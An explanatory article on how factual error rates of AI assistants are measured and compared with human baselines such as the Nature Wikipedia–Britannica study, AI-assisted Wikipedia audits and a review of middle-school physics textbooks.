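# Factual reliability targets for AI assistants, measured against encyclopedias, textbooks and expert advice

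## What a factual error rate is, and why compare assistants with human sources

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary written or spoken language. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on a huge body of text to produce similar text. Their output is usually fluent and often true, but fluency does not indicate truth. Engineers call a fluent falsehood a hallucination. An assistant's factual error rate is the share of its statements or answers that are wrong. A target is the error rate that a system must or should stay below.

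People relied on faulty sources long before AI assistants existed. Encyclopedias and textbooks contain errors, and tax offices sometimes give wrong advice, as auditors have found by having staff pose as ordinary callers. Error rates for these human sources can therefore be set beside those for assistants, but whether the comparison is valid depends on how the errors were counted in each case.

A user learns very little from being told that an assistant "makes mistakes". Google prints the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. That notice would be true whether the summaries were wrong once in a million searches or every other time. Published error rates also vary widely. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported that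 four leading assistants got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gave 57% for financial questions. Yet OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the hallucination rate of the company's GPT-5.2 Thinking model below 1% in five fields, including finance and tax, when the model could browse the web. These figures come from different tests with different questions, so a reader can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the gap is due to the assistants and how much to the way errors were measured.

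### What auditors count

An audit is a planned check of a sample of statements or answers against evidence, to estimate how often the source is wrong. The smallest thing an auditor can check is a claim, which is a single statement that is true or false by itself. "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987" is one claim, and a sentence that also gives the museum's address contains two. Real prose is rarely this easy to split into claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used a language model to extract them in five steps. The model split each sentence, replaced pronouns with names, restored missing times and causes, added context that the sentence left out, and checked that the result was concrete enough to verify.

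Even then, people disagree about which statements to count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes one such dispute. SAFE, an automatic checking method from 2024, drops claims that it classes as irrelevant. Critics objected that this step also discards many checkable claims, and they built VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable ones. Either choice changes the denominator of the error rate.

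An error is a claim that the evidence contradicts. The claim above, from an AI Overview, is an error because the museum opened in 1986. Its severity, meaning the harm or misunderstanding it could cause, is very low. A wrong dose of a medicine also counts as one error but could kill someone, so auditors need to rate severity separately. Some published figures measure severity. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". This figure doesn't show how many of the other answers contained smaller errors.

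Source support is a separate measure of whether the source cited for a claim says what the claim says. For the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi checked both accuracy and source support in 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder reported that the share of correct AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% after Google changed the underlying model, while the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

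A person or, increasingly, another AI model has to decide what counts as an error. Oumi used its own checking model, and OpenAI's card describes using a language model with web access for the same job. These judges can make mistakes, and the answer key can also be wrong. Google objected that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions Oumi used, contains incorrect information.

An assistant may also give no answer. An abstention is a reply such as "I don't know" or a referral elsewhere, and it is neither right nor wrong. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Judged by right answers alone, o4-mini wins narrowly, though it produced almost three times as many false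 ones. And the false answers still need a denominator:

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

The bottom row follows the formula in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partial answers. The rate is a good measure of what a model does when it does not know the answer, but it overstates a user's chance of getting a wrong one. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12%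 of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get fully right, so its "hallucination rate" is above 50%.

Headline figures called hallucination rates can measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2%. The 51% is a share of the questions that Astra failed to get right. The 4.2% comes from an internal test, and probably measures how often the model misstates its own abilities rather than facts about the world. The announcement reports that Astra misstated its abilities a third as often as its predecessor, and the predecessor's figure in the table, 12.2%, is about three times Astra's.

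An error rate measured on a sample of answers is an estimate of the true rate. An auditor can show its uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample by a method whose ranges would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, the interval is roughly 2% to 11%. With 50 wrong out of 1,000, it narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%.

Outsiders cannot work out that range for Astra's 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini (2026) that the system card, in which OpenAI describes its safety tests, omits even the number of test items. Forlini's article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% within hours of first publishing it and restored 4.2% by the next evening. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few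 percentage points". That much noise hardly matters for a score of 97%, but it can be as large as an error rate of 2% or 4%.

### The unit decides the number

An encyclopedia article with 60 checkable claims, 3 of them false, has an error rate of 5% by claim (3 ÷ 60) and 100% by article, because the only article in the sample contains an error. If an assistant gives 100 answers with five claims each, and 5 of those answers contain one false claim each, its error rate is 5% by answer (5 ÷ 100) and 1% by claim (5 ÷ 500).

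Accurate figures can still produce misleading comparisons. Comparing the article's 5% with the assistant's 5% makes the two look equally reliable, although the article's claims are wrong five times as often. Comparing the article's 100% with the assistant's 1% makes the encyclopedia look worthless.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of the model's ChatGPT answers were free of errors with web search and 88.0% without it. It adds that error rates by claim are "far lower", since most responses contain many claims. The model's system card reports both the share of all claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major factual error.

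No fixed multiple converts the error rate per claim into the error rate per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of its 2025 models, gives both. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses had a major wrong claim. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the two figures were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.8%. The chart also implies that o3 made about nine claims per response. If its errors had been spread at random, roughly 70% of its responses would have contained at least one. Only 22% contained a major one, so either the errors were concentrated in a minority of responses, or most of them were minor, or both, but the two percentages alone don't show which.

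Claims of improvement have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported that individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than with GPT-5.2, and full responses 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures compare one model with another, and neither is an error rate. A third fewer errors could mean a fall from 30% to 20% or from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The choice of unit can also affect how people judge accuracy. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, collected accuracy ratings of whole answers on a three-point scale and separate verdicts on each section. Few answers got a low overall rating, yet most had an error in at least one section. Even when every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". This is a strong reason to doubt any survey that asks people, expert or not, whether an answer was accurate on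 the whole.

An error rate also depends on the choice of questions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that it called representative of real ChatGPT conversations. For the newer model, it used conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company warns that error rates on such a set should be much higher than in ordinary use and should not be read as the ordinary rate. The set is fine for comparing Astra with its predecessor, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Astra misleads a typical user, or therefore to compare Astra with an encyclopedia.

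### What "tolerated" can mean

People call an error rate "tolerated" in quite different situations. So even if they keep using a source with a known error rate, that alone doesn't settle whether an assistant should have to do better.

Sometimes a rule sets a limit on errors. For example, a contract with a telephone help line might allow two wrong answers in every hundred. Whoever chose that number can defend it or change it.

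A reader who loses money by acting on a false sentence in a reference book may have no case against the publisher, for example because the reader has no contract with the publisher or can't prove that the sentence caused the loss. A court that rejects the claim for such reasons has not ruled that any particular error rate, such as 5%, is acceptable.

Sometimes people keep using a source after its errors become known. This is the easiest evidence of acceptance to find, but also the weakest. The errors may be known only to a few specialists. When the journal *Nature* counted about three inaccuracies in the average science entry of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 2005, the information scientist Michael Twidale predicted that people would "find it shocking". If Twidale was right, earlier readers had trusted *Britannica* without knowing its error rate, so we can't tell from their loyalty what rate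 they would have accepted. Other people know about a source's errors but have no choice. Taxpayers who doubt the tax office's advice, for example, have no competing tax office to ask.

Google warns users that AI Overviews can contain errors but doesn't tell them how many, so the fact that someone reads them every day does not mean they have agreed to 9% of them being wrong. Calling a measured error rate an accepted one requires further evidence that people knew roughly what the rate was and could have used another source.

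### Why use a human baseline at all

A baseline is the measured error rate of a human source, used as a point of comparison. Without one, the implicit standard is perfection, which no source meets, so knowing that a source falls short doesn't help someone choose where to get an answer. A baseline helps address the question The Decoder raised about Oumi's figures: do users end up with more correct information than they would without AI Overviews? The websites they would otherwise have read can also be wrong. Twidale made the same point about print encyclopedias, which had long been considered the gold standard but turned out to be "an 18-carat standard, not a 24-carat one".

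A baseline can reverse how we interpret a score. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes a test of 350 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The median expert got 22.1% of them right, so a model that got 30% would outperform that expert, even though its score would look poor against a standard of 100%. For hallucinations, the system card compares the model only with earlier OpenAI models. This shows whether the company is making progress, but not whether its assistant is more reliable than the human sources people could use instead.

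According to *HumanVQA* (2026), only 49 of 101 benchmarks that test AI models with questions about images report any human baseline, and only one of those 49 reports how much time the people were given. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to give human results with their statistical uncertainty, or to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

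The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. This is sensible for measuring general ability but suits factual reliability less well, because people don't usually take factual questions to a random adult. Without an assistant, someone with a tax question would call an adviser, look up the answer or guess, and each of those has its own error rate.

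The main doubt about human baselines is that the sources differ in kind. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a distinction between performance and competence, which means that people and machines may score differently because testers gave them the task differently, not because their abilities differ. Encyclopedias are harder still to compare with assistants because they don't take a test. Their editors choose the subjects, and every reader sees the same sentences. An assistant takes whatever question comes and writes a new reply each time, and identical searches seconds apart can produce different AI Overviews. Even if an article and an assistant are both 5% wrong, the article's errors mislead every reader until an editor fixes them, while the assistant's errors may differ for each user and there is no page to correct. Whether this invalidates the comparison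 or only complicates it depends on the details of the audits.

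## Encyclopedias: expert review of matched articles

In the best-known audit of encyclopedias, published in December 2005, *Nature* compared Wikipedia, which volunteers write and anyone can edit, with the website of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which relies on professional editors and expert contributors. Britannica criticized nearly every step of the study and *Nature* answered in public, so outsiders can see how each choice affected the error count.

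### From expert comments to a count

*Nature*'s reporters each chose 10 to 15 scientific terms from their own beat without first looking at either encyclopedia, according to a note from the journal's editors quoted on Wikipedia's external peer review page. The team then dropped terms that had no entry in Britannica (Wikipedia covered all of them) and terms whose two entries differed vastly in length. The results therefore apply only to topics that both encyclopedias covered, and missing entries did not count against Britannica.

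*Nature* sent 50 pairs of entries to experts on the subjects and got back 42 usable reviews. Each expert read one pair without knowing which entry came from which encyclopedia. They looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and wrote comments rather than giving scores.

The journalists then turned the comments into numbers, which took more judgement than is apparent from the totals. According to their notes, quoted in Encyclopædia Britannica's rebuttal of the study, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), they ignored some omissions because a typical reader would probably not need the missing information. They also ignored complaints about bad phrasing unless it "significantly hindered understanding". They did not ask the experts for sources.

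The reviewers found 162 problems in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, counting omissions and misleading statements as well as false claims. Only eight of the 285 problems were serious, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, and each encyclopedia had four.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in 42 articles | 162 | 123 |
| Problems per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Articles with at least one problem | 38 (90%) | 40 (95%) |
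| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Problems per 1,000 words, by volunteers' word counts | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Britannica had fewer problems per article, but Wikipedia had more articles with none. *Nature study* (2005), published in Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper, The Signpost, also reports that Britannica's entry had fewer problems in 22 pairs, Wikipedia's had fewer in 10, and the other 10 pairs were tied.

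Britannica's lead is fairly fragile. Reviewers found 19 problems in Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's, a difference that accounts for 11 of the 39 problems separating the totals. If the 42 topics were a random sample, the article-by-article counts would give a 95% confidence interval of almost zero to about 1.8 for Wikipedia's excess problems per article. So Britannica was probably ahead, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

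The last row of the table needs the most caution. After the study came out, Wikipedia volunteers counted 22,733 words in Britannica's 42 articles and 45,254 in Wikipedia's. By those counts, Britannica had about 50% more problems per word. But the volunteers counted words on the live websites, not in the texts the experts had read, and *Nature* said it had chosen entries of roughly equal length. If the lengths were equal, Wikipedia had about a third more problems per word, as it did per article.

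The volunteers never managed to reconcile these accounts. Wikipedia's article on West Nile virus had 1,320 words to Britannica's 245, and a year earlier it was already more than four times as long as Britannica's. The Signpost reported that an early version of the count had missed some of Britannica's text, which made Wikipedia look better than it should have. One commenter on Wikipedia's external peer review page objected to dividing omissions by word count, since leaving something out of a 5,000-word article is arguably worse than leaving it out of a 1,000-word one.

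Nobody counted the claims in these articles, so the study gives no error rate by claim.

### Britannica's objections and Nature's replies

Britannica published its rebuttal in March 2006 and asked for a retraction, which Nature (2006) refused. When Britannica repeated its complaints in newspaper advertisements, the journal answered them point by point.

Several complaints were about the texts the experts received. The expert on lipids, the group of substances that includes fats, saw only the 350-word introduction to Britannica's 6,000-word article. Two of the three problems counted in that article were omissions. *Nature* replied that it had deliberately compared summaries where an encyclopedia had a main entry linked to more detailed ones, and that it took care not to count missing details that nobody would expect in a summary. One of the omissions was the difference between saturated and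 unsaturated fats, which a summary could reasonably mention. But Britannica said the rest of the article covered it, so the count doesn't measure what a reader of the whole article would have learned.

The journalists also spliced texts together. For the aldol reaction, which chemists use to join carbon compounds, they combined passages from two Britannica entries and, according to Britannica, added a linking clause of their own. *Nature* conceded that this may have confused the expert, but said that two of the four problems were factual errors unrelated to the splicing. It argued that using both entries was generally fairer to Britannica, because an expert who saw only one might have complained about missing material that was in the other.

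Some of the Britannica texts came from its yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. *Nature* replied that it had compared websites, and that a search of Britannica's site returned results from all these publications. That is a good reason to include the texts in a test of what visitors to the site would read, but not in a test of how accurate the main encyclopedia is.

The complaint that *Nature* had not checked whether its experts' criticisms were right was more damaging, and *Nature* admitted it was true. The only problem it counted in Britannica's article on Pythagoras' theorem was the spelling of an Italian town's name. The expert wanted "Crotona", but Encyclopædia Britannica cited the U.S. Board on Geographic Names and several atlases in support of "Crotone".

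Britannica also objected that many "omissions" were editorial choices. Its article on the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, described the reaction in words. The expert wanted the chemical equation too, and its absence was the only problem counted against the article. The journalists had meant to ignore omissions that wouldn't matter to a typical reader, so it's hard to see why they counted this one.

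In at least seven of Britannica's 42 articles, the only problem counted was one that the company disputed. If Britannica was right about all seven, the share of its articles with a problem falls from 95% to 79% or less.

Britannica also complained that a simple total treats all mistakes alike. *Nature* pointed out that it had reported the serious errors separately, but four in each encyclopedia are too few to support much of a conclusion. If serious errors occur at random, four in 42 articles is compatible with a true average anywhere from about one in 40 articles to one in four.

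Some of Britannica's objections were weak. Its article had called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family, and the expert said he was the 13th. Britannica replied that scholars disagree about whether he was the 13th or 14th surviving child, but as *Nature* noted, "17th" was wrong either way. *Nature*'s original article had given "14th child" as an example of a minor mistake, which must have been Wikipedia's, since Britannica had "17th". If scholars do disagree, then Wikipedia was also marked down because of the experts' unchecked opinions.

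### What blinding protects

*Nature*'s main defence was that the experts did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from. It argued that their mistakes would therefore have raised both encyclopedias' error totals about equally, and the comparison would stand.

This holds only for mistakes that are unrelated to the source. The journalists who prepared the texts and counted the problems knew where the entries came from, or could easily have found out, so blinding the experts doesn't prevent bad splicing or uneven counting. The Signpost reported that several people thought a reader could probably have recognized each encyclopedia by its content despite the blinding. Britannica also argued that confusing articles are harder to fact-check. If so, the experts may have missed more errors in Wikipedia, since several of them had called its entries poorly structured and confusing.

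Suppose, though, that blinding worked perfectly. The number of problems that an expert reports in an article is then

reported problems = (detection rate × real problems) + false alarms,

where the detection rate is the share of the real problems that the expert finds, and a false alarm is a complaint about something that was fine. Blinding makes the detection rate and the number of false alarms roughly the same for both encyclopedias. It doesn't reveal what they are. The same reported averages, 2.9 for Britannica and 3.9 for Wikipedia, fit very different real ones:

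| If the experts found | and raised per article | Real problems per article, Britannica | Real problems per article, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| every problem | no false alarms | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| every problem | one false alarm | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| half of the problems | no false alarms | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| half of the problems | one false alarm | 3.9 | 5.7 |

Wikipedia has more problems than Britannica in every row, so the ranking is reliable, but Britannica's own figure varies by a factor of three. That doesn't matter to someone who is only choosing between the two encyclopedias. It does matter to someone who wants to require that an AI assistant be at least as accurate as Britannica, because they need Britannica's own figure, and blinding doesn't make that figure reliable.

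The dispute gives a sense of how uncertain the figure is. *Nature* noted that Britannica had challenged fewer than half of the 123 problems reviewers found in it. If every challenge was correct, at least 62 problems would remain, or about 1.5 per article instead of 2.9. If the same share of the complaints about Wikipedia was also wrong, Wikipedia would still have about a third more problems than Britannica, so *Nature*'s comparison could hold.

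These numbers leave out the problems the experts missed. Only one expert reviewed each pair, so nobody could compare two experts' lists to estimate how many problems neither had found. A target for AI based on the figure of 2.9 could therefore be too lax or too strict.

### Later expert comparisons

In 2012 Epic, a British e-learning company, and researchers at the University of Oxford ran a small pilot study for the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia. Academics rated Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish and Arabic alongside entries from other online encyclopedias, including Britannica. Wikipedia did well on accuracy in the English comparison, but the ratings only rank the encyclopedias and can't show how many claims were wrong.

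Medical researchers came closer to measuring an error rate per claim. In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014) picked 100 drugs at random from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich learn about. They extracted statements about each drug, such as its uses, mechanism and side effects, from two standard German textbooks and kept only those that appeared in both. Then they looked for each statement in the German Wikipedia.

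The researchers put Wikipedia's accuracy at 99.7% and its completeness at 83.8%. They define accuracy as the number of correct statements in Wikipedia divided by all the statements that the textbooks share. Wikipedia contained only 83.8% of those shared statements, so its accuracy under that definition could not exceed 83.8%. They presumably divided by only the shared statements that Wikipedia contained, which gives an error rate of 0.3%.

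This rate is far lower than *Nature*'s study might suggest, largely because of the method. The researchers checked only facts that two textbooks agreed on, which are likely to be the best-established facts about a drug. A false sentence about something the textbooks didn't both cover, such as the drug's history, could not count as an error. The researchers also counted omissions separately. Wikipedia lacked 224 of the shared statements, and a panel of six pharmacology lecturers judged 84 of these relevant to students. If Kräenbring and colleagues had counted the 84 as problems, as *Nature*'s journalists probably would have, the rate would have been about 6% rather than 0.3%.

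They also describe an earlier study in which Clauson and colleagues looked for answers to a fixed set of drug questions in Wikipedia and in Medscape's professional drug database. Medscape had answers to 82.5% of the questions and Wikipedia to 40%. Many of Wikipedia's gaps concerned doses, which editors aren't supposed to cover in detail under its style guide. So Wikipedia can look almost perfect when checked against a list of textbook facts, yet lack answers to most questions on the same kind of subject. The second result may be more useful for comparison with AI assistants, because people go to an assistant with a question. Wikipedia's gaps are more like an assistant's abstentions than its errors, because they don't give the reader false information.

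### Using AI to find the errors

Expert review is slow, which limited *Nature* to 42 pairs of articles. AI can search far more text, though people still have to confirm what it finds.

In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, described a month-long experiment that began in October 2025. Each day he took the featured article from Wikipedia's main page. Only about 0.1% of articles are featured, and they have passed the volunteers' strictest quality review. Bayer gave ChatGPT a link to each one, told it to find at least one error, and then checked every allegation, often after extensive background reading.

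Bayer's table gives verdicts on 56 alleged errors in 31 articles. He accepted 38, rejected 13, found the evidence inconclusive for four, and judged that one did not apply. Twenty-eight articles (90%) had at least one error that he accepted. Some were trivial, such as converting 5 miles to 10 kilometres instead of 8. Others were more substantial. One article credited an archaeologist with an excavation that other people had led, and another said that a species of weasel does not eat reptiles or insects, although other sources report that it does.

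ChatGPT made several of the rejected allegations because it misread the page, for example by reporting that words were missing when they were there. In another case, it relied on an ancient historian and called a date in an article on Carthage unsupported, but the modern book cited in the article gave that date. ChatGPT may not have had access to the book. An AI auditor that can read only online sources will tend to wrongly flag claims based on print sources.

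As in *Nature*'s study, people disagreed about what counts as an error. According to an article on the British fourpenny coin, it and the threepence "could not co-exist". ChatGPT flagged this as an error because the coins had circulated together for about ten years, and Bayer accepted the correction but called it a bit nitpicky. Another editor, Wehwalt, replied that the sentence meant only that the coins could not last together. Reversing that one verdict would lower the share of articles with an error from 90% to 87%.

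Other editors objected to Bayer's headline because the featured articles on the main page are not a random sample. The selection favours variety and, according to one editor, articles that gained featured status recently. This is a fair criticism of the figure as an estimate for all featured articles.

A more basic reason not to make much of the 90% is that nearly any long article will contain at least one mistake. If an article makes 500 claims and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 92%. An encyclopedia with articles of that length could therefore get more than 99% of its claims right and still have errors in about 90% of its articles. *Nature* found at least one problem in the same share of Wikipedia's articles in 2005, but the two audits covered different kinds of articles and counted different things, so the match doesn't mean that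 quality stayed the same for 20 years.

The 38 confirmed errors do not give an error rate either, because ChatGPT usually stopped after one or two allegations per article, as the request allowed, and Bayer did not count the correct claims. The articles contained an average of at least 1.2 errors each, and the real number could be much higher.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%).

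The researchers call the 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions and nobody confirmed the 656 facts it did not flag. The bound applies to contradictions, not errors, because when two statements conflict, the one in the sample may be true. The paper gives an example from a different dataset, in which a statement correctly says that a French nobleman received a title in 1515. The statement counts as inconsistent because a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title 23 years too early. CLAIRE also can't detect a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. The share of false facts in Wikipedia could therefore be below or above 3.3%.

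The paper's figures for individual subjects are even harder to interpret. It reports inconsistency rates of 17.7% for history, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. Every category figure in its text is well above the overall rate of 3.3%, but an overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates, so it can't be lower than all of them. An appendix describes the same figures as a distribution of "potentially inconsistent" claims across categories. If they are each subject's share of the claims that CLAIRE flagged, history's share may be the largest partly because Wikipedia has a lot of history. In that case, the figures don't show that a statement about history is three times as likely to be wrong as one about mathematics.

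Semnani and colleagues also used CLAIRE on AmbigQA, a set of questions for testing AI systems, with answers taken from Wikipedia. They estimated that 4.0% of its examples conflict with other information in Wikipedia. An AI system could lose points on such a question for giving the answer that another Wikipedia article supports.

One test suggests how much these methods depend on letting the AI look things up. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) used newspaper articles rather than encyclopedias. The researchers, who worked at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, collected 147 errors that its papers had printed and later corrected, then asked GPT-5.4 to find them without consulting any outside source. The model's F1 score was 10.6% for picking out the sentences with errors and 16.9% for marking the exact words. F1 combines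 the share of errors that a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so scores this low mean that the model missed most of the errors, raised many false alarms, or both.

The same model did much better on errors that the researchers planted by swapping names, numbers and dates in articles, scoring 43.8% for sentences and 52.0% for words. A detection rate measured on planted errors is therefore likely to overstate how well an AI auditor finds real ones. Real errors have already got past a writer and an editor, so they are likely to be hard to spot.

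### Why more effort finds more errors

In a small experiment by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The articles came from the same pool, so an auditor who didn't know the tools differed would have concluded that one set was much less reliable than the other.

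Bayer's experiment suggests something similar about featured articles. One had given a wrong end date for a Confederate politician's term for almost 13 years, and the article on the Gunpowder Plot had given a sheriff the wrong title for almost 16. Before October 2025, an audit that relied on errors found by readers, editors and reviewers would have missed both.

An audit finds more of an encyclopedia's errors when it has more reviewers, more time per claim, better search tools, or access to sources that earlier reviewers did not have. The measured error rate then rises towards the real one, even though the encyclopedia has not become any worse.

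More searching also helps with claims that an auditor can't settle, which can far outnumber errors. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini had written from memory. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence contradicted only 1.2% of the claims, but 30.5% were unverifiable. Some of those may be false, and a more thorough search could show which ones.

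Checking whether alleged errors are real lowers the error count. Bayer did not accept 18 of the 56 errors that ChatGPT alleged. Human reviewers could not confirm 21 of the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged, which lowered the contradiction rate from 6.3% to 3.3%. *Nature*'s journalists filtered the experts' complaints for importance but did not check whether they were true, so their count could be too high. It could also be too low, because only one expert read each pair of articles.

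An encyclopedia's error rate is therefore usable as a baseline only if the auditor also reports who searched for errors, with what tools and for how long, and who confirmed them. The assistant's answers should also be checked in the same way. If one expert reads an encyclopedia article once, while an automatic checker runs a web search on every claim in an assistant's answer, the encyclopedia will probably look more accurate than it is.

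## Textbooks: line-by-line review and official approval

Another way to audit a text is to read all of it and list every fault. In 1998 the David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave the physicist John Hubisz a grant to do this for the physical science in American middle-school textbooks, which are for students aged about 11 to 14. *Review of Middle School Physical Science Texts* concluded that none of the books his team reviewed was scientifically accurate.

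### How the reviewers worked

Hubisz first wrote to the publishers for copies, but none replied. When he telephoned, only two would talk to him. The reviewers found most of the books through school districts they knew. Some of these books were more than ten years old but still in use. The reviewers concentrated on 12 popular titles. *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds* (Galley, 2001) reports that an estimated 80% of US middle-school students read them. So the review covered what most students were reading, though the books were not a random sample.

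Most of the nine reviewers taught or had taught physics, and several had long worked with middle-school teachers. One, Howard Lyon, was a musician who had found more than 80 mistakes in his daughter's textbook. At least two people read each major book. They noted every error except misprints and judged the reading level, pictures, experiments and whether the material suited the students' age.

Some of the mistakes were basic. One book stated Newton's first law as saying only that a moving object keeps moving when no outside force acts on it, omitting that its speed and direction stay the same. Another series drew the equator through Texas and Tallahassee, more than 3,000 kilometres too far north. It also taught that elephants call to each other at about 400 hertz and that this is too low for people to hear, although people can hear that pitch, which is near the middle of a piano keyboard.

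But the reviewers also listed many things that an auditor who counts false claims would leave out or argue about:

| What the reviewers objected to | Is it a false claim? |
|---|---|
| The Moon's gravity is a sixth of the Earth's because its mass is a sixth | Yes: its mass is about an eightieth |
| Newton's first law without "at constant velocity" | Arguably: the statement is incomplete |
| A reversed photograph, with the Statue of Liberty's torch in her left hand | The picture is wrong, but no sentence is |
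| An apple with a mass of 0.1 kg | No: it is a small apple, but such apples exist |
| Recommending *Tom Sawyer* rather than *Huckleberry Finn* to learn about rafting | No |

Hubisz was more disturbed by substantive mistakes than by the most quotable errors. He told Galley that the misplaced equator was merely a production error, as was a photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt captioned as a silicon crystal.

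### Why the list gives no error rate

The full list of errors ran to more than 500 pages, which Hubisz cut to a report of about 100. Nobody counted the claims that the reviewers found correct, so an error rate can't be calculated.

The dispute over one book, Prentice-Hall's *Exploring Physical Science*, shows why that matters. Critics said it had hundreds of errors. According to Hubisz, a spokesman for the publisher answered that five or six were normal for a book of that scope. The reviewers suggested that professionals should get things right at least 99% of the time. The book had more than 800 pages. If each page made ten checkable claims, six errors would be an error rate of less than 0.1%, and 300 errors would be nearly 4%. The first 80 or so errors Lyon found would be about 1%, the reviewers' limit. With 30 claims per page, even 300 errors would be only 1.25%. The reviewers may well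 have been right that the book was poor, but they never worked out whether it met their standard.

Prentice-Hall's books also got more scrutiny than the others. Lyon had been writing to the company for years before the study, and Hubisz acknowledged that it might seem "unduly picked upon". The team investigated the backgrounds of Prentice-Hall's listed authors much more thoroughly than it did for the other books. A longer list of errors for Prentice-Hall is therefore weak evidence that its books were worse than a rival's.

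No one independent checked the reviewers' work either, and they made mistakes. They corrected Newton's year of birth from 1642 to 1643, but both are right because he was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar then used in England, which is 4 January 1643 by the modern one. The report also gives two figures for how much water shrinks under pressure, one ten times the other. These mistakes don't overturn the criticism of the textbooks, but the list of errors includes some false alarms, as does *Nature*'s count of problems in encyclopedias.

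In February 2001 Jane Jackson of Arizona State University posted excerpts from the report to Phys-L, a mailing list for physics teachers. A subscriber called Jack replied that the report mostly did not seem to cite "any of the so-called errors". That was a fair complaint about the excerpts, in which Jackson had replaced many pages of examples with notes that examples followed, but it is less fair to the full report, which gives page numbers for hundreds of faults. Readers of the report still could not check the roughly 400 pages that Hubisz had cut.

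### New printings with new errors

Publishers who received lists of errors tended to reply that they had corrected them in the next printing. When Hubisz's team checked the new printings, it found "some corrections and often more errors".

Lyon followed *Exploring Physical Science* through several printings. After he complained, his daughter's school district in Pennsylvania wrote a 34-page booklet of corrections, and the publisher paid to print it. In September 1996 the publisher sent a new printing that showed the Statue of Liberty holding her torch in the correct hand but called Ronstadt a silicon crystal. The next printing replaced a faulty graph of freezing water with a table in which a train travelled 2 kilometres in 0 minutes. The publisher had promised that the fifth printing would contain all the corrections, but when it was out, by November 1997, Lyon found that it fixed some errors,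 kept most of them and added new ones.

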